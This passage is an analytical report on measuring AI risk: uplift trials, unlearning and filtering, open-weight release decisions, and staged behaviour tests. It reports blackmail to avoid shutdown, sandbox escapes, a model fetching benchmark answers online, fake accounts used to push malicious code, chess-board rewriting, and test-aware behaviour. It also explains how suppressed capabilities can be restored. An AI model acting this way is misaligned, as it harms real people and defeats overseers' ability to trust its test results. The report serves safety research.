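However, current models still have trouble deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) describe a test that their company, Gamow Labs, built from 20 decisions in real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An AI agent receives the records the scientists had at the time and must choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which the company based on the laboratory's decisions. The agents usually interpreted earlier experiments well, and after a one-sentence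 hint they often showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

An experienced scientist can often supply that hint, while a novice may not realise that anything is missing. Models from late 2026 might therefore still help experts more than novices with such decisions. The 41% probably understates how well agents handle ordinary choices, because the company made tasks harder if an AI system solved them too easily. Another competent laboratory might also have chosen a different next step.

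### Too few successes

The Active Site trial was large for a laboratory study, but too few people completed the core tasks for it to reliably detect a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

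People with models were 0.79 times as likely as people without them to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result therefore can't rule out that models more than doubled a novice's chances. But only four of the 77 people with models succeeded, so the underlying success rate for similar people under the same conditions was very probably below 13%.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had almost the opposite problem, because the task was too easy for the comparison group. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a chosen protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the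 five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

The gap narrowed after a second attempt. Four of the five people with the model had succeeded, and the paper gives the figure for the other group as three of five. But it reports only one success in that group on the first attempt and one more on the second, for a total of two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the final figures don't show what either group could have done without that help.

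The pilot is more useful for showing how the model went wrong. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could use images and sound repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid that error, but some people found that its long answers slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should concentrate on how a model helps or hinders people, because the studies will rarely be large enough for a reliable statistical test.

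Both trials were too small to settle whether models gave modest help, but their size doesn't explain why so few people succeeded even with models. For DNA assembly, the strongest explanation is bad advice, made worse by poor questions, since about half of those who requested materials ended up with a plan that couldn't work. Among people whose plans were sound, most failures were probably due to a lack of practical skill or time.

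### Trials with experts

A model that gives a novice little help might still be useful to a specialist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The Active Site trial does not test this, but some of Anthropic's do. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran one trial on virology procedures and another on catastrophic biological scenarios. In the virology trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Plans written with the model still contained more than four critical errors on average.

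These trials bear mainly on Anthropic's higher biological threshold, for new types of weapon. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below the threshold too, because persistent weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

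The newest results concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts had 16 hours to write a report with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. For Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, thought they could not have finished in time without the model.

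No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to Anthropic, the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it often overestimated how new an idea was or how much a technical detail mattered. The number of days saved measures how much work the model did, not whether the plan would succeed. Graders also estimated that number, and a comparison with teams that had no model would be more convincing.

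Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the higher threshold, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He also doubts that such an exercise would give advance warning if a later model suddenly overcame its weaknesses. Still, in both the expert exercise and the novice trial, models were more useful for producing information than for reaching a working result.

### How forecasters changed their estimates

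The Active Site result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked what share of each group would complete the core tasks:

| | With models | Internet only |
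|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for beginners, although 17 virologists are too few to generalize from. The median forecast implied that models would make success about 2.25 times as likely. In the trial, people with models succeeded far less often than the forecast 27%, but the interval for the models' effect is wide enough to include that ratio.

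The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Part of that change may have come from seeing one another's forecasts, which they received with the trial's results.

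A small change is reasonable because the question included accidental releases, and because someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would also have to obtain materials and avoid detection, which the trial did not test. But the forecasters did think that laboratory uplift mattered. When they considered a hypothetical 2026 trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded and only 5% of those without them did, their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

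After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that people with access to models would have a success rate of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before SecureBio and RAND published their evidence about the models' mistakes. If better advice removes a large obstacle in DNA assembly, 7% may be too low.

### What the 2025 result says about models of late 2026

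The trial is still a good reason not to treat a score as a measure of uplift. o3 was already beating most specialists on virology questions when the trial began, yet access to o3 and other leading 2025 models did not detectably increase novices' success at the core tasks. A developer that wants to infer practical help from a newer model's higher score needs new evidence that higher scores correspond to more help.

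The results for the internet group will also stay useful longer than those for the group with models. About 7% of such novices can complete the core tasks without AI under these conditions. METR considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do by themselves. If a future trial finds a success rate of 20% with models, readers can compare it with the 7% baseline.

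The Active Site trial can't show that models of late 2026 provide little uplift, because AI companies replace their models every few months. METR counts four new leading models that came out while the trial was running. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have since risen from about 44% to 61%, and Rodriguez and colleagues give more direct evidence that models' advice has improved on problems from the trial itself.

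Better advice may not help novices as much as it should, because they would still have to know what to ask, follow the answer and carry out the work. The 18% limit on the earlier estimate shows how another difficult task could hold them back. But people may become better at using models, and other companies may build software that makes the models easier to use in a laboratory. METR therefore warns that a trial can underestimate what a model will eventually help people do.

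The trial was also easier than a real attempt at misuse in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find. But participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks, when a determined attacker could keep going.

In September 2026, without waiting for another laboratory trial, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent predecessors. That decision is compatible with the 2025 result. The trial couldn't rule out that older models doubled novices' chances of success, so it can't establish that a newer model is safe without safeguards. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work,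 so it remains unclear how many more novices would succeed with the better advice.

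## Whether suppressed knowledge still counts as danger

A model that gives beginners little practical help today may still contain knowledge that would help someone later, so developers often try to suppress that knowledge before release. But every copy of the model's weights retains what the model learned, and further training can make suppressed knowledge usable again. This is where the comparison with residual THC is weakest, because residual THC fades and did not measurably impair the San Diego drivers.

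Suppressed knowledge may be a hazard in itself, because people have repeatedly recovered answers that a model had stopped giving. By contrast, nothing in the driving studies suggests that leftover THC can make a sober person intoxicated again. An accurate test of the suppressed model can still miss the hazard, because it measures only what the model does while the suppression holds.

### Three ways to reduce a capability

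Refusal training is one of three main ways developers reduce a dangerous capability. They train a finished model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. The model still has the facts it would need to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Samyak Jain and colleagues, who found that this sort of training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities without changing the abilities themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the inner workings of models, cites the same argument.

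Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model without harming its other abilities. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 unlearning methods, divides them into two families. Some change the model's weights, for instance by penalising the model for reproducing certain facts or by training it to reply that it doesn't know. Others leave the weights alone and alter the model's input, internal activity or written reasoning while it runs. Methods in the second family can only mask an ability, while those in the first are meant to remove it, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether they do.

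In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the text before training, so the model never learns it. This is the least convenient method, because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch to filter out anything new.

### How much knowledge returns after unlearning

In 2024 it was unclear whether unlearning removed information or only made it harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed that fact only if the weights would now look the same had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

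I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the correct answer. I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, even a perfect inspection of the weights would reveal nothing about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and used unlearning to try to remove them all from a model. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining contained no information about the test facts, so a model that answered correctly must still have had them in its weights.

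Researchers tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. After retraining, the model's accuracy on facts from its original training returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved with the same retraining. Stronger unlearning damaged the model's other knowledge and often still failed to prevent this recovery.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge remained, because the questions had four options and guessing would get a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores would lower the recovery rate to about 79%. Either way, most of the information was still there.

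Two checks make the result more convincing. Deeb and Roger invented birthdays for fictional people, then took a model that had never seen them and retrained it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them. They also built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden but still present. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning, and retraining raised it to 83%.

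Unlearning worked better on birthdays that the researchers had recently added to an ordinary model, with a recovery rate below 35% for two of the three methods. A developer who tests unlearning on recently added facts could therefore become too confident that it removes knowledge from the original training, where a model would pick up most of its dangerous knowledge. The experiment also covers only facts. A skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces, so nobody could retrain a model on some of the pieces and test it on the rest.

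Newer experiments support the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. In ordinary tests, it suppressed knowledge about as well as data filtering did, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on general text unrelated to biology. Businesses often train open models further on their own documents, which could accidentally restore suppressed knowledge.

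Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with one of the unlearning methods from the 2024 study, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much retraining each model needed to do as well on medical text as a model that had learned the subject normally. Among their largest models, the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as much text as the best filtered model. Unlearning's disadvantage grew with model size, which is discouraging because the models that worry people most are far larger than the ones tested.

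### Models that never learned the material

In the best-known test of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about biology that could be misused. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

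They measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

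The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think obtaining good training text would be harder. The harmless questions and documents they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

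Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when shown a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the same problem for models with search tools, which can look up what their training left out. A filtered model has lost the disposition to answer from memory but still has the disposition to answer from a source it can read.

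O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model would add little. This is reasonable for facts that are easy to find and use, but less convincing when the hard part is choosing among many sources, as many novices found when they had to pick the right pieces of DNA in the Active Site trial. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, although no tested combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

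Rathi and Radford's filter was more precise, removing individual medical words and phrases from training rather than whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One of its answers to a health question began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". An unfiltered model could have reached the same level on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the difference was only about thirtyfold.

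Filtering worked better as the models grew, but even the largest was about 1,500 times smaller than the leading open models of late 2026. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered one, so a developer could combine filtering with refusal training. However, removing a model's medical knowledge to prevent misuse also makes it useless to doctors. Filtering also made the models slightly worse at biology, which the researchers had wanted to preserve.

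The results so far suggest that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast these facts with propensities such as producing abusive text. When other researchers filtered abusive text out of the training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Hacking falls between the two because it requires some specialist knowledge but also skills that a model learns from ordinary programming.

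### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI noticed that the model was becoming steadily better at exploiting software flaws, which it had not set out to teach. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the final stage, when the model learns by trial and error. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

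The company also tested a version trained with the material left in, which makes this a rare comparison at full scale. The test asks a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
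| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material left in | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or 17%. This percentage may understate the effect, because scores have little room to rise as they approach 100%. The released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% failed by the version without the removal. On the logistic scale used in educational testing, which adjusts for the limited room near 100%, the removal undid about 27% of the gain. Roughly three quarters or more of the improvement remained by either measure.

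Most of the gain probably came from general skill. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, testing ideas and correcting its own mistakes will also get better at finding and exploiting flaws, even if nobody has trained it to attack anything.

But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so its training still included whatever security text K3 had learned from. That text can't explain the whole improvement, because K3 was trained on it too and solved only a third of the tasks. However, better general training may have made the old knowledge more useful, and the filter may have missed some newer material. To separate these explanations, Moonshot would have had to train a model from scratch without security text.

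The released model is still a very capable attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran it on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three new ranges as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither model completed the hardest range. Even a much lower score would not have made Kimi harmless. K3 solved only 33.3% of Moonshot's tasks, but it had escaped from a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

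According to Maier, Moonshot justifies the release by saying that it does not want open models to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that it believes K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. DeepSeek's higher score supports the view that this release added little to what attackers could already download. AISI's tests suggest otherwise for longer attacks, because K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach that level on its ranges.

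### Hosted models and public weights

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 have similar hacking skills on those ranges, but they pose different risks because Anthropic runs its model on computers it controls. Users can only send requests, and Anthropic can filter them, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and repair safeguards that have failed.

It makes sense to judge such a model together with its safeguards, as Choi and Gundersen would judge the glass together with its packing. The hidden ability still matters because the safeguards may fail. Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways to get around even leading companies' filters with few resources. A developer therefore needs to know both what the model can do without safeguards and how often the safeguards fail. A low failure rate can justify offering a hosted model that would be dangerous without them.

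Once a model's weights are public, anyone can modify it, and its developer can't monitor how people use the copies. The Decoder quotes AISI as warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer should therefore judge the model by what it can do after a skilled person has tried to restore its abilities. By that standard, refusal training adds little safety and unlearning has so far added little more, while filtering the training data at least forces the person to find the missing material.

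As more people download an open model, it also becomes more likely that one of them will remove its safeguards. Suppose 5,000 skilled people download it, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of removing the safeguards and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Everyone else can then use the altered copy without any skill. Someone who gets around a hosted model's filters may also share the method, but the company can block it for all users.

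However, hosting a model protects the wider world only temporarily. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at cyberattacks, and its newer results suggest that the gap has broadly held. So safeguards on a hosted model give defenders about half a year to prepare before attackers can download a similarly capable one. That time may be valuable because defenders can use the hosted model to find and fix flaws first.

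A stricter standard could take away benefits of open weights. AISI mentions that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and use them for safety research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering could also let a company keep sensitive knowledge out of a hosted model's weights and store it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for people the company trusts.

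### Would every knowledgeable model be dangerous?

Critics can object that if suppressed knowledge counts as danger, any knowledgeable system would be dangerous. A model that can explain how vaccines work contains a good deal of information about viruses, and one that can repair software can often find ways to break it. With enough further training, someone could teach almost any model almost anything, so a rule based on what a model might be made to do would resemble zero tolerance for THC. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing the information completely, and that making it sufficiently hard to reach could be enough.

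The objection succeeds against a rule that counts every trace, but a more reasonable measure of the hazard compares what someone must put into a model with what they get out. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, retraining on 628 facts brought back others that the researchers had not supplied, so an attacker would not have had to find the recovered facts. When filtering has worked, the attacker must first collect the missing material, and someone who can do that may have little need for the model.

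A filtered model can therefore serve as a baseline. If a model with suppressed knowledge needs as much retraining as one that never had the knowledge, the trace makes almost no difference. If it needs 13 times less, as in Rathi and Radford's comparison, the trace helps an attacker a great deal. Developers could set a threshold for this ratio, but measuring it would require training a second model, which would be extremely expensive at the scale of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

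Suppressed knowledge must also bring somebody closer to causing harm to count as danger. There is some reason to doubt that it does in biology, because novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained no detectable advantage on the core tasks from models that knew a great deal. There is less reason to doubt it in hacking, where a model can use its knowledge to carry out the attack itself. But filtering has so far removed less of the ability in hacking than in biology, and Moonshot would probably have had to release a model that was worse at programming to remove much more.

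## Whether behaviour tests reveal a standing disposition

Removing knowledge from a model limits its abilities but doesn't determine how it will use the ones it still has, so developers also test its propensity to misbehave. They mostly do this by staging situations in which misbehaving would help the model reach its goal.

### From one scenario to a tendency

Testers give the model a role, a goal and some tools, such as an email account. They add an obstacle and leave a forbidden route around it, such as a file containing someone else's password. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so they repeat the scenario many times and count how often it takes the forbidden route. Careful testers also run a version without the obstacle or the forbidden route, to find out which feature changes the result.

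The count estimates how often the model misbehaves in that scenario. A developer wants to know how often it will misbehave in real use, which also depends on how often such situations come up:

R = Σ P(s) × P(m | s)

R is the overall rate of misconduct, P(s) is the share of real tasks that involve situation s, and P(m | s) is the chance that the model misbehaves in that situation. Suppose a model misbehaves 90% of the time in a situation that occurs in one real task in ten million. Over 100 million tasks, that situation would lead to about nine cases of misconduct. A situation that occurs in one task in a thousand would lead to about 1,000 cases, even if the model misbehaved only 1% of the time.

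A staged test estimates P(m | s) for one situation, and the estimate is useful only if the model would behave the same way if the situation were real. A high rate may therefore mean little if the scenario is far-fetched, and a low rate may mean little if the model recognised the test or the testers left out the situation that would have provoked the behaviour.

### The 2025 blackmail scenarios

The best-known staged tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

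Newer models have replaced all five, and the rates never described ordinary use. In a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, but that it thought the models had acted from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap. Even so, the result was an early sign that a model's behaviour in a test might depend on whether it recognised the test.

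### Training text about misbehaving AI

The models may have behaved this way because their training data contained so much about rebellious machines, both in fiction and in serious writing about AI risk. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed mainly in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

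The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For some of the questions, the artificial documents had described similar situations. The researchers held back the other questions to see whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

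| Training text | Questions with similar documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which is fairly good evidence that ordinary writing about AI contributes to them. The evidence that adding stories of bad behaviour makes a model worse is weaker, because those stories raised the rate by only six points, to about the rate expected from random choice, and had no effect on the held-back questions. Stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to situations the stories did not describe.

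All four models then went through the same later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose initial training had included text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But when they added such stories only towards the end of the initial training, the harmful effect could outlast the later training.

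These experiments show that text about AI can change which action a model chooses. They don't show how much of the blackmail in Anthropic's tests was caused by such text, because the models were far smaller than the ones Anthropic tested, chose between two written answers, and could not have carried out a long task with tools.

Other causes are possible. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from a Chimp* that training text also contains many schemes by which people deceive one another or gain power, so a model could learn blackmail without reading anything about AI. They add that a model can learn to pursue its goals by harmful means when developers reward it for the wrong thing.

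### A learned habit can still be real

A habit that a model picked up from stories can still be a real disposition, because where a habit came from doesn't determine whether it is real. People who grew up in Britain learned to drive on the left, and their disposition to do so is real enough that they may feel it when they first drive in France. A model's habit of refusing harmful requests also comes from training, and developers rely on it.

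Testers can find out whether a model has a disposition by creating the conditions that should trigger it and varying the details. If the blackmail stopped when they changed the names or replaced the affair with another secret, the model would have only a narrow disposition to continue one kind of story. If the blackmail persisted through many such changes and through further training, the disposition would be broader and more worrying. Tice and colleagues provide some evidence of persistence, since the difference between their models lasted through identical later training.

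The comparison with cannabis could mislead here because, unlike leftover THC, a habit left over from training can determine what a model does today. Tracing a habit to science fiction in the training data can help a developer prevent it, but does not show that the model is safe.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, make a different objection, that the experiments are too weak to establish what models tend to do. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

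A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers wrote down impressive moments like this without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all the interactions between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but did little more than ask for an orange repeatedly. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

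Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming, beginning with its reliance on anecdotes. In one story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack a proper comparison. Researchers may tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down, then describe its failure to shut down as resistance. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavered just as often, the shutdown result would probably reflect conflicting instructions rather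 than a wish to survive.

They also criticise researchers for having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and for describing models as having beliefs and intentions when simpler explanations are available. The researchers may see what they expect to see, as the police officers in the San Diego trial apparently did when they attributed almost every poor performance to cannabis.

Summerfield and colleagues use the blackmail scenario as one of their main examples. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues therefore think we can learn little from it about how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived situation. They compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage.

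This is a good objection to treating 96% as a forecast of ordinary behaviour, but the comparison with an actor is less reassuring. An actor knows what is part of the play and uses harmless props. If a model has access to a working email account, a threat it sends while only playing a blackmailer still reaches a real person.

Summerfield and colleagues ask for better experiments on scheming. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models, and they accept some of the existing evidence, including a study in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a powerful opponent.

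### Tests that reached real people

A year after the paper appeared, an incident in AISI's own tests showed the limits of the comparison with an actor. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left its internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

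The testers had not written this person into the scenario or steered the model towards the fake accounts. But they had asked it to break into a network, and they had turned off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Nine in 43 therefore does not estimate how often the model would do such things for an ordinary user.

In its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as part of the simulation. If that had been a reasonable mistake, the incident would be better evidence about the test than about the model. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulated environment and found that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They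 found similar but less prominent behaviour in models from other companies.

They therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This makes sense, because a model that too easily concludes that nothing is real could also be dangerous outside a test.

A model can also have good reason to mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because the environment was misconfigured. These cases are weaker evidence of a harmful tendency than AISI's.

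Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other cases as serious as these four. That suggests such incidents are rare, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access. In most of the others, the model probably could not have reached a real system.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's newer models appear to behave much better. In one test, Anthropic weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model, and recorded whether the model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes the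 improvement.

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. UK AISI found that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a result it published with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, as drivers slow down when they see a police car, so the test may be a poor guide to how the model usually behaves.

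According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests.

If Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved when it recognised a test and otherwise misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 did, recognising about 92% of the scenarios (1 − 3.1/39) would lower its misbehaviour rate from 39% to 3.1%. AISI's figure is 96%, so recognition could in principle account for the entire improvement.

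However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes a more relevant figure from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. If Mythos 5.2 behaved well in 43% of the sandbox scenarios for that reason and was otherwise like Mythos 5, it would still have misbehaved in about 22% of them (0.57 × 39%). On that assumption, most of the improvement must have another cause, such as better training.

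Claude Opus 5.5 also provides some evidence that training helped. Its sandbox rate was 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2's, although awareness of a test shaped its choices in fewer transcripts (36%). But these figures come from different sets of tests, and, as cheema complains, Anthropic has given little indication of how much recognising a test changes its models' behaviour, or in which direction.

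Researchers can measure that effect by changing a single cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a honeypot task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line, which said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7% but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

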